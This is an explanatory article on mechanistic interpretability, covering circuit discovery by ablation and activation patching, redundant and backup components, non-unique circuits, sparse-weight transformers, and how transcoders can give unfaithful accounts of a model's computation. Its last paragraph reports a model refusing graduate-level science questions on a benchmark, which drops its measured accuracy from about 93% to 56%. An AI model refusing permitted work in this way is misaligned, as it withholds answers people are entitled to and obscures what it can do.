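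A loose bound is even harder to interpret. It may mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right and nobody has found a good way to prove it, because small errors can build up in a proof without building up in the network. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became useless. Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty with modular addition. Their integration account was off by only 3% to 5% when they checked every input, but the best upper bounds on the error that they could prove with a short calculation were 48% to 70%. They attribute the gap to not fully understanding how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

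## Circuits found by removing parts of a model

Language models are too large for anyone to examine every weight and run every input, so researchers usually choose one narrow behaviour and look for the part of the model that produces it. They treat the model as a graph whose *nodes* are components such as attention heads or neurons. An *edge* joins two nodes when the output of the earlier one feeds into the later one. A *circuit* is a subset of these nodes and edges that researchers offer as an explanation of the behaviour.

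Researchers look for a circuit by removing parts of a model and checking whether it can still do the task. If it can, the remaining parts are enough for the task, but the intact model may do it differently.

### Ablation and activation patching

Removing a part, or *ablation*, means replacing its activation with a value that carries no information about the input. Zero is the obvious choice, but it can be far outside the activation's normal range. If a neuron's activation normally stays between 8 and 10, later layers may rely on receiving about 9, and a zero would disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. *Mean ablation* avoids this by using the neuron's average activation over some set of inputs.

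*Activation patching* takes the replacement value from another input. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of "The manager", which can continue with "is", and "The managers", which needs "are". An experimenter records a head's activation on "The managers", inserts it while the model reads "The manager", and measures how far the output shifts towards "are". This is *noising*, which tests whether the model needed the original activation. *Denoising*, which Li, Guo and Andreas used in their shuffling experiments, starts from the altered phrase and tests whether restoring an original activation brings back the original answer.

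Researchers can test a whole circuit in two similar ways. In the sufficiency test, they ablate everything outside the circuit and check that the model still does the task. In the necessity test, they ablate only the circuit and check that performance collapses. Necessity here applies only to the trained model being tested, and another model might do the same task without any such circuit.

Searching by hand is slow, so researchers have automated it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which goes through the edges one at a time and replaces the value passing along each with the value from an altered input. If the model's output probabilities change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge permanently. Other methods give every part an on-off switch and use gradient descent to set all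 the switches together, minimising the error on the task plus a penalty for each part left on.

All these methods remove the parts of a model that the task doesn't require. They are designed to produce small circuits, so finding one doesn't support the minimality inference that the model does nothing else.

### When either of two parts is enough

Suppose heads x and y each output 1 when they find the answer, and the model combines their outputs as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), a formula Conmy and colleagues use. With both heads on, the result is 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1. With one on, it is 1 − ReLU(0) = 1, and with neither on, it is 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. So the model gives the right answer if either head works.

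If ACDC tests x first, removing x doesn't change the output, so ACDC deletes it. Removing y would now change the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps y. If it had tested y first, it would have kept x instead. The resulting circuit passes the sufficiency test, but it misdescribes the model, which adds the outputs of both heads. The necessity test reveals the mistake, because the full model still outputs 1 when only y is removed.

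Mueller traces this problem to the definition of a cause used in these experiments, which goes back to David Hume and David Lewis. Under this definition, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. When two causes are each enough to produce an effect, neither meets this condition, so an experimenter who removes one part at a time will miss both.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, compare this case, which they call an OR gate, with two others. The formulas here are simple examples of each:

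| Gate | Example | Both heads on | One on | Neither on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | ReLU(x + y − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ADDER | x + y | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Noising starts with both heads on and removes one, so it detects the heads in the AND and ADDER gates but misses those in the OR gate. Denoising starts with both heads off and restores one, so it detects the heads in the OR and ADDER gates but misses those in the AND gate. Most pruning methods use noising. Chen and colleagues proved that the smallest circuit that best matches the model's output needs only one edge from each OR gate, and it can be any of that gate's edges. Which edge survives depends on the search order in ACDC and on the switches' starting values in methods that use switches.

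Their remedy is to run noising and denoising together. In GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, the combined method found circuits that varied less from run to run and did more damage when removed. These circuits matched the model's output about as well as those from noising alone, so checking only that match would not have revealed the parts that noising alone missed. On one well-studied task, the OR gates almost always joined edges that did the same job. This is somewhat reassuring, because a circuit that leaves out one of two such edges can still correctly describe what the model computes, even though it misidentifies where the computation happens.

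Pruning can also miss the early steps of a computation. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who ducks when a boulder rolls towards her. She survives because she ducked, and she ducked because of the boulder, but she would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, removing part of a network can change an intermediate step without changing the final output. In one published circuit for continuing numbered lists, the component that promotes the next item had no inputs. Mueller found earlier detectors for numbers and increasing sequences by searching for parts that affect that component rather than the answer.

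### The indirect-object circuit and its backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described the best-known circuit in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. It is enough to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. They concluded that the model does roughly this with 26 of its 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that John is repeated, others steer attention away from John, and heads called *name movers* copy the remaining name to the output.

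They had evidence for this besides the procedure working. They traced effects backwards from the output, patching one path at a time, and also tested individual heads. For example, when a name mover attends fully to a name, that name is among its five strongest outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For their ablations, they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice.

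To check for missing parts, Wang and colleagues then removed all the name movers at once. The model's preference for Mary over John, measured as the difference between the scores it gives the two names, fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over. The researchers called the eight most important ones *backup name movers*. Before the removal, four of these had behaved much like name movers, while the rest had done other things, such as copying both names equally. The researchers suspect the backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so it learns to work without them.

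Backup heads create a further difficulty because they take on the main role only after the usual heads are removed, whereas both heads in the OR gate contribute all the time. Ablation can therefore change the mechanism it is supposed to reveal. If a pruning method removed the name movers first, it could end up with a circuit built on backup heads, which would do the task in a way the intact model hardly uses.

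In response, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria. Let F be the average score difference between the right and wrong names, M the whole model, C the circuit, and K any set of parts within C.

- *Faithfulness*: |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit does about as well as the model.
- *Completeness*: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every K, so the circuit and the model still match after losing the same parts.
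- *Minimality*: for every part of C, there is some K such that removing the part as well as K makes a large difference to the circuit.

Their "faithfulness" compares only performance, so a circuit can score well on it without going through the same steps as the model. In the two-head example, the circuit {y} performs as well as the model but is incomplete, because removing y drops the circuit's score to 0 while the model's stays at 1. The full pair {x, y} is complete. It also counts as minimal, because once either head is removed, removing the other lowers performance. Minimality in this sense rules out useless parts but doesn't require the smallest set that works.

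The 26-head circuit achieved 87% of the model's score difference, and every part made a difference of at least 1% in some test. Fully checking completeness would mean testing all of the roughly 67 million subsets of the 26 heads. The circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that made the circuit and the model differ by 87% of the original score difference. These sets usually mixed heads of several kinds, and nobody had an explanation for them.

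The circuit did lead to a correct prediction about the intact model. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, an extra sentence that repeats Mary should make it choose John more often. With such a sentence, the model ranked John above Mary 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. This supports the claim that the model detects repeated names, although Wang and colleagues note that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

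### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Researchers can test every possible circuit in a network if it is small enough. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained such networks on logic functions. Their main example is XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They took a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, ran every possible subnetwork on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

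They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, but several labels can fit the same neuron. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs might have an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if everything above 0.5 counts as "on", and AND if the cut-off is 1.5. Both labels match the activations, and the options multiply across the neurons in a circuit. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

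These numbers partly reflect an easy test, since an interpretation only had to fit the activations. Méloux and colleagues also used a stricter test, which starts from an algorithm and looks for a part of the network that might be running it. XOR, for instance, can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". A match is perfect if changing an intermediate value in the network always has the same effect on the output as changing it in the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. This result is more worrying, because both algorithms passed a test that intervenes on the network.

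As the width of the networks' hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training one network on more logic functions at once, up to about four, reduced these numbers but didn't make the explanation unique. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

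XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so it rules out few explanations. A language model handles far more varied inputs, which should rule out many explanations, but it also has far more parts, which make new ones possible. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be absent from large models, but argue that anyone who believes this needs to show why.

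### Different circuits with the same function

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, looked for the same problem in five language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five again, and the model had to copy the target. The researchers drew the words from four bands, by how common they are in the training text, and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times for each condition and model, with new prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits.

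Any one of these circuits could have been taken as the explanation. In models above 70 million parameters, each circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Removing the circuit cut accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than half a percent in the others. Yet circuits for the same model could be very different. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands had an average overlap of 37% (the number of edges in both divided by the number in either), and two from the same band overlapped by 39%. Circuits therefore differed almost as much within a band as between bands, but someone who compared just two from different bands could easily have concluded that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

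More than one circuit can pass both the sufficiency and the necessity tests. Suppose a model has one circuit made of parts A and B and another made of A and C, and each can perform the task alone. Removing either circuit removes A, which stops both.

The differences between the circuits hardly affected what they did. When edges found in only one band's circuits were added to the edges common to all conditions, they helped on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. When Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped internal states between prompts from different bands, the output of these larger models followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time.

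The researchers checked that their method could detect different mechanisms where they exist. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a word from the prompt or recalling a memorised pairing, depending on the first token. Separate ablations confirmed in six of these models that the rules relied on different components. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 21%, and the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models gave results similar to those for copying, but did not include the swapping experiments.

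The study also shows how much a circuit's score can depend on how researchers test it. An attention head sends its output to many later components, and a circuit usually includes only some of those connections. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the connections in the circuit. The more common *source-level* evaluation keeps every outgoing connection from any component that has at least one in the circuit. For the edges common to all five conditions in the largest model, accuracy was about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a difference of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 in the smallest model. A circuit can therefore score well at source level partly because of connections outside it.

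The phrase "one mechanism" in the title is slightly stronger than the evidence supports. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results directly show that the search is unstable and that the smallest circuit is not unique, but they leave open whether the models contain several independent routes to the answer. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge for the whole prompt, so two circuits that differ only in the words at which they use an edge would look identical. Circuits built from finer units, such as the readable parts of a transcoder, might differ in ways this study could not detect.

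### Training models to have small circuits

If circuits in ordinary models are large and tangled, one option is to train models whose circuits are easier to separate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections. The researchers then used mean ablation to prune the models on 20 simple tasks. At the same level of performance, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those from an ordinary model of similar ability.

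Some of these circuits are simple enough to describe completely. One, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a Python string with the matching quotation mark. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another registers whether the mark is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. Gao and colleagues also ran the necessity test, and removing the circuits severely damaged performance.

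Their strongest evidence comes from a task in which the model must close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another. In the circuit, one attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all the preceding text, and a later head outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 40 tokens they average only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. They also predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could make it close a simple list with two brackets. They then found both errors in the unpruned model. A circuit that only reproduced the right answers might not have shown how the unpruned model fails.

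Gao and colleagues acknowledge that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. They also write that mean ablation is "not a perfect measure of faithfulness" and that full confidence would need a stricter test, such as causal scrubbing. In that test, researchers replace activations with those from other inputs whenever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference.

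### What a replication found

In 2026, another researcher repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but the result on the third was weaker and less consistent. The circuits again looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that they did not show how the models worked.

One test used a pronoun task and a nonsense version of it. In the real task, the model must predict "he" or "she" after a phrase about a named person, and a circuit of about 10 nodes can do this. In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, but pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with more than 95% accuracy.

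This can happen because deleting parts changes what a model computes. Suppose one part adds 3 to the score for "is" after male names and another subtracts 3. They cancel in the intact model, but deleting the second makes the model favour "is" after male names. A search that chooses among thousands of parts can put together behaviour that the intact model never showed. Earlier researchers had even obtained good performance on image tasks by choosing which parts of a random, untrained network to keep.

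Pruning also changed how the surviving parts worked, so an accurate description of the pruned circuits would be wrong about the original models. To pick the pronoun, one head in the original model attended strongly to the name. After pruning, it attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because the remaining value nodes responded to names and little else. In another circuit, one node responded positively to male names before pruning and negatively to female names afterward. A third circuit used a node to detect questions, although in the intact model the node's activity at the end of a sentence did not show whether the sentence was a question.

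The clearest failure involved sentences like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", which should continue with "her". The pruning data always paired a man with a woman, so matching the gender of the first name worked as well as choosing the opposite gender to the second. The two rules give different answers for "when Rita was at the store, Mia urged", where the second rule gives "him" instead of "her". The researcher pruned one model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target performance. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 in these cases, so it cannot have been relying only on the second rule.

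These results are stronger evidence against the pruning method than against sparse training. The replication also used zero ablation, which produced smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. The researcher later suggested that mean ablation might have been more accurate, though the circuit for the pronoun task would have had about 100 more nodes. The results don't overturn the bracket-counting circuit, because it correctly predicted errors in the intact model.

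### Proposed repairs

One proposal is to switch off random subsets of the parts outside the circuit, rather than all of them at once, and require the circuit to work every time. This would catch the two parts that cancel, because the false circuit fails whenever the part that subtracts 3 is left on. A stricter version searches for the subset whose removal does the most damage. Because such a search can break even a correct circuit by exploiting random noise, it must choose one subset for a whole batch of prompts.

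Neither version would catch a missing part of an OR gate. The circuit {y} outputs 1 whether x is on or off, so it passes every time. To find x, one has to remove y from the intact model, as in the necessity and completeness tests, or use denoising.

Another repair is to record the scaling factors used for normalisation in the intact model and reuse them in the pruned one. Normalisation rescales a model's activations to a standard size, which can exaggerate weak signals after pruning. Suppose the signal for the right answer has size 1 in a vector of length 10. If pruning removes most of the rest and leaves a vector of length 2, rescaling makes the same signal five times stronger than it was in the intact model. A few weak contributors can then appear to be enough for the task. In the replication, reusing the original scaling factors made the circuits much larger. It improved their answers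 on same-gender prompts in one model but made them worse in a smaller one.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. In their experiments, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points. The method filters out random noise well, but it can also discard real redundancy. If three heads are interchangeable and each of three runs keeps a different one, a majority vote rejects all three. Researchers who want to find everything the model uses should also test together the edges that appear in only some runs.

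### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model, and several explanations might do so equally well. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

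Méloux and colleagues doubt that people who want a single explanation can find it by choosing the smallest. Many candidates are about the same size, and one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out, and in testing it against several criteria.

How much uniqueness matters depends on where the remaining explanations differ. In the two-head example, "the model uses x" and "the model uses y" are both incomplete, and the full explanation is that the model uses both. The two pronoun rules, by contrast, give different answers when both names have the same gender, so a researcher can use such prompts to test which rule the model follows. If two explanations predict the same output for every prompt, either is enough to predict the model's answers. But someone who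 wants to stop a behaviour by removing the responsible part needs to know every route to it, because removing only y would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

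## Simplified replacement models

A circuit built from attention heads and neurons can be hard to interpret. Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Many researchers therefore train a second network to imitate part of the model with only a few units active at a time, and look for circuits in that network. Its units are usually easier to label than neurons, but any circuit found there is part of the second network, and the original model may get the same results through different steps.

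### Transcoders

A *transcoder* is a wide network, with few units active at once, that imitates one or more layers of a model in readable parts. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders in 2024 as substitutes for MLP layers, where so many neurons are active together that circuits become too large to follow. In the simplest version, the transcoder takes the input x of an MLP layer and computes

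z = ReLU(W_in x + b_in),  ŷ = W_out z + b_out

The entries of z are the activations of its units, which researchers call *features*. Training makes ŷ close to the real layer's output y by minimising

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × (a penalty for active features)

where a larger λ gives up more accuracy to have fewer features active. Neither term depends on how the original layer computes y.

A *cross-layer transcoder* spans all of a model's layers. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained one on each of two language models. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and every later MLP. To study a prompt, the researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder, hold the attention patterns fixed, and draw an *attribution graph*. Most of its nodes are active features, and its arrows show how much each node adds to another's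 input.

Graphs from a cross-layer transcoder have much shorter paths than graphs from a separate transcoder for each layer. For one example prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph merged into features in layer 1. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature and the two kinds then reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph doesn't show. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also does this, their cross-layer graph is unfaithful.

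### How often the substitute gives the same answer

One test is to replace all of a model's MLP layers with a transcoder and check whether the most probable next token stays the same. Ameisen and colleagues found that it did on about 50% of prompts for an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, which had 10 million features. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% token accuracy for GPT-2 small, with an average of 79 active features.

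Image models show a similar loss. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that performance stayed close to the original model's when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer for every part of the image. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 MLPs in an image generator, and the generator's pictures kept their overall composition but lost fine detail.

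*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) reports a "replacement score" of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model. This score is the share of influence in an attribution graph that travels through features rather than unexplained errors, so it doesn't mean the substitute gives the same answer as the original model 80% of the time.

For a single prompt, researchers normally correct the replacement model by adding back, at each layer, the difference between its output and the original model's. If attention and normalisation are also held fixed, the corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt. This makes the attribution graph easier to analyse, but the match is not evidence that the two models share a mechanism, because the same correction would make even an untrained transcoder match.

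### A feature that memorises one input

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) presents a small example in which a transcoder learns the wrong mechanism even for a single layer. Olah points out that a single-layer transcoder has limited room to go wrong, because it has to reproduce the model's state after that layer. Similarly, two sorting programs that must have identical memory contents after every step are probably the same program.

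The original network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using a pair of ReLU units, as in the Pizza algorithm for modular addition:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it learned almost exactly these pairs.

He then made one list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in about 5% of the training data. The original network needs three active units for this list, one for each 1. The transcoder instead developed a feature that adds

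p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output (this λ is a weight inside the feature, not the penalty setting above). Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. For the repeated list, p·x is 3, so the ReLU gives 1 and the feature produces the whole answer by itself. For a list with a single 1, p·x is at most 1 and the feature stays off. The features that would normally handle the first three numbers had shifted so that they no longer responded to p. The transcoder therefore had one active feature where the original has three active units, which lowered its penalty. Nothing in the original recognises p as a special case.

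Memorising features formed only when the data contained a repeated list and the training penalised active features. More repetition or a stronger penalty made them more likely. Such a feature would be hard to judge in a real language model, because the model may well have memorised some repeated text itself, in which case the transcoder's feature would correctly reflect the model.

### Matching derivatives

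The two mechanisms give the same answer for p but react differently to a small change. If the first number drops from 1 to 0.9, the original's first output drops to 0.9 and the others stay at 1. In the transcoder, p·x drops to 2.9, so the memorising feature lowers all three outputs to 0.9. The *Jacobian* is the table of these sensitivities, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For the first three numbers, the two Jacobians at p are

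original: [ 1 0 0 ; 0 1 0 ; 0 0 1 ]  transcoder: [ 1 1 1 ; 1 1 1 ; 1 1 1 ]

Olah proposed adding a third term to the training objective, the squared difference between the two tables, which here is 6. Calculating the full tables for a large layer would take a great deal of compute. A less demanding method estimates the difference by nudging the input in random directions and comparing how the two outputs change. In the toy example, this removed the memorising feature, although the features for the first three numbers remained slightly off.

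Training can partly defeat this test. It can produce a transcoder with features whose large weights strongly affect the derivatives, but whose biases are so negative that the features are barely active and add little to the penalty. Olah reduced this problem by using a penalty closer to a plain count of active features.

He also thinks that a good transcoder shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly. If the original spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian will contain one strong pattern for that concept and nine weak ones left over from the rest. Matching the weak patterns would clutter the explanation.

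More fundamentally, the method cannot expose a transcoder that gives the right output on every input but uses a different mechanism from the model's, because two mechanisms that compute the same function everywhere have the same Jacobian. It can expose a transcoder that is right only on its training data. Olah presents all of this as preliminary and low-confidence.

### A two-step computation turned into a table

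Cross-layer transcoders have more room to diverge, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to later ones. A later study tested this on a network whose mechanism the researchers had built by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. Its first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1),  f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1),  h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

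and its second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. So e + f is 1 exactly when a XOR b is true, and g + h does the same for c and d. When both XORs are true, e + f + g + h is 2 and i is 1. Otherwise the sum is 1 or 0, and i is 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available in each layer. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly but used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four each activate on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and write the values of e to h and of i directly. The other four each activate on a case where one XOR is false, and cancel the corresponding values. Together, the eight features work as a lookup table from a, b, c and d to the answer.

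In the original network, i depends on e to h. Cutting the connection between the two layers left the network unable to compute the answer. The transcoder's circuit leaves this step out. Separate transcoders for each layer did include it. The second one read only e to h, although a to d were also available.

The penalty helps to explain the shortcut. If it counts active features, a feature that is already active can write to any number of later layers without increasing the penalty. Ameisen and colleagues use a penalty that also depends on the size of a feature's output weights, but it treats the weights for all layers as one vector. A feature that writes to nine layers with weights of length 1 has a vector of length √9 = 3, while nine separate features that each write to one layer would have a total length of 9. The penalty is reduced in the same way whether one feature replaces a chain of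 Copenhagen features or skips a real step.

The researchers suggested penalizing each layer's output weights separately, or letting features write only to the next few layers, but had tested neither. A reader who tried something like the first while training transcoders for Qwen 3 models saw little change in the distribution of active features across layers.

### Signs of the same shortcut in language models

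Nobody knows the true mechanism of a language model in this much detail, so the researchers looked for indirect signs. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders, trained together on the same data, had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers compared published transcoders of both types on a mixture of memorised and ordinary text. In the cross-layer graphs, almost all of the contribution to the top answer came from the first two layers, while in the per-layer graphs it built up steadily with depth.

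The two methods also gave different explanations of how Gemma completes the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and others that promoted forms of "sell". Suppressing the verb features changed the model's answer to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. They found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, which made the completion look like pure memorisation.

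This evidence fits the theory, but it doesn't show which graph is right about the licence. The researchers accept that Gemma may use a shallow lookup and that the intermediate steps may be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders. The steering results suggest that the verb features affect the answer, but they don't rule out a memorised route that also contributes. A table is also much easier to build for 16 inputs than for ordinary text.

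The bias towards early layers seems to be milder in a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a transcoder for Qwen3-8B divide 360 active features among 36 layers, an average of ten each. Layer 3 received 13.8, although early layers are easy to reproduce, and the last layer received 0.9. They give the same explanation, that early features can write to later layers with little extra penalty. But the largest share, 14.4, went to layer 16, in the part of the model that was hardest to reproduce.

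Goodfire compared a cross-layer transcoder with an earlier account of how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". That account had found neurons that promote years later than the starting year, across many starting years. Some of the transcoder's features worked only for a narrow range of starting years, and one affected the prediction only when the starting year was 1711, which looks more like an entry in a lookup table than a general rule. But Goodfire had selected these features using the 1711 prompt, which made features specific to that year more likely to be picked.

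### Is faithfulness more than good prediction?

Some readers of the XOR study questioned whether the missing step mattered. One suggested testing inputs other than 1 and −1, where the transcoder might give wrong answers, and said unfaithfulness mattered to them only if it led to wrong predictions about behaviour on new inputs. One of the researchers replied that two models could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their answers would match on every input, but an explanation of how one model works would be wrong for the other.

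The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because changing an activation can distinguish mechanisms that give the same answer on every input. Suppose both XORs are true, with e and g equal to 1, and an experimenter sets e to 0. The original then computes ReLU(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 − 1) = 0, so its answer changes. The transcoder's circuit has no path from e to i, so it predicts no change. A wrong explanation can therefore be right about all 16 inputs and still make wrong predictions about interventions. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to monitor or alter the intermediate step, though not to someone who only wants to forecast the network's answers.

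### Comparing transcoders with the model's own neurons

If a transcoder can invent features, it is worth checking how much it improves on the original neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) kept only the most active neurons in each layer, around 50 per token, and trained a simple linear correction for the layer's output. Models with these reduced layers gave next-token probabilities closer to the original model's than models with transcoders did. The transcoders were better at reproducing the MLP layers' outputs, so some of what they reproduce makes little difference to the model's predictions.

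The researchers also compared the transcoders' Jacobians with those of the real layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Nearly all of that similarity came from *neuron features*, whose input and output weights both closely match those of a single neuron. These features made up more than half of all feature activations in late layers. The remaining features together had a similarity of only about 0.05. When the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, usually more than half of the features that reappeared were neuron features.

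These results suggest that many of the other features reflect the transcoder's training more than the model's mechanism. They aren't conclusive, because Olah's argument about concepts spread over several neurons implies that even a good transcoder would not match the Jacobian perfectly. Shabalin and Piotrowski also didn't test whether changing the features has the effects a faithful transcoder would predict.

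Transcoder features did match specific phrases better than single neurons. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself about 76% of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. The researchers are unsure how far the original model itself represents such features.

Most of this work used per-layer transcoders. In a preliminary check of two cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it tended to resemble any neuron. This pattern is expected if the connections to later layers are shortcuts, but it could also arise if the model really does spread a concept over several layers.

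### Testing the graph on the original model

The main defence of attribution graphs is that researchers can test them on the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses an example in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, a Texas feature became active before the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with a California feature in the original model, the model answered "Sacramento".

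Šekrst and Geld argue that this check is partly independent of the transcoder, because the answer comes from the original model. If the graph were wrong about the computation, the effects it predicts would tend not to appear. But the feature the researchers change still comes from the transcoder, so Šekrst and Geld think the check reduces the problem without removing it.

Broader tests found only partial agreement between the substitute and the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compared how strongly one feature influences another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they made the same changes in the substitute and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably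 over further layers. In their case studies, they usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, so those tests are fairly coarse.

Such experiments are also much better at confirming steps in a graph than at finding missing ones. The transcoder for the XOR network has no active second-layer feature, so its graph has nothing to alter at that step. To discover the omission, someone has to disturb the original network's neurons at that step and notice that the answer changes, even though the graph shows no activity there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists reliable ways to detect unfaithful cross-layer transcoders as an open problem. Until researchers have them, the absence of a planning feature from a graph is weak evidence that the model did not plan.

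## Behavioural tests and capability elicitation

Researchers can also study a model by giving it tasks and scoring its answers. These tests need no access to the weights, and they measure the model itself instead of a pruned or simplified copy. But the score depends on the test's setup as well as on the model.

### What passes and failures show

A model that gets 95 of 100 new parity questions right must have some method that usually works, but the score doesn't show what that method is. People tend to name tests after the ability a person would use to pass them, such as arithmetic or reasoning, which makes it easy to assume that a model that passes has that ability.

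A model that fails a task may lack the ability, but it may also have misread the question, run out of time or refused to answer. The article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When testers counted refusals as failures, the model's accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, although its knowledge of science was the same in both cases.

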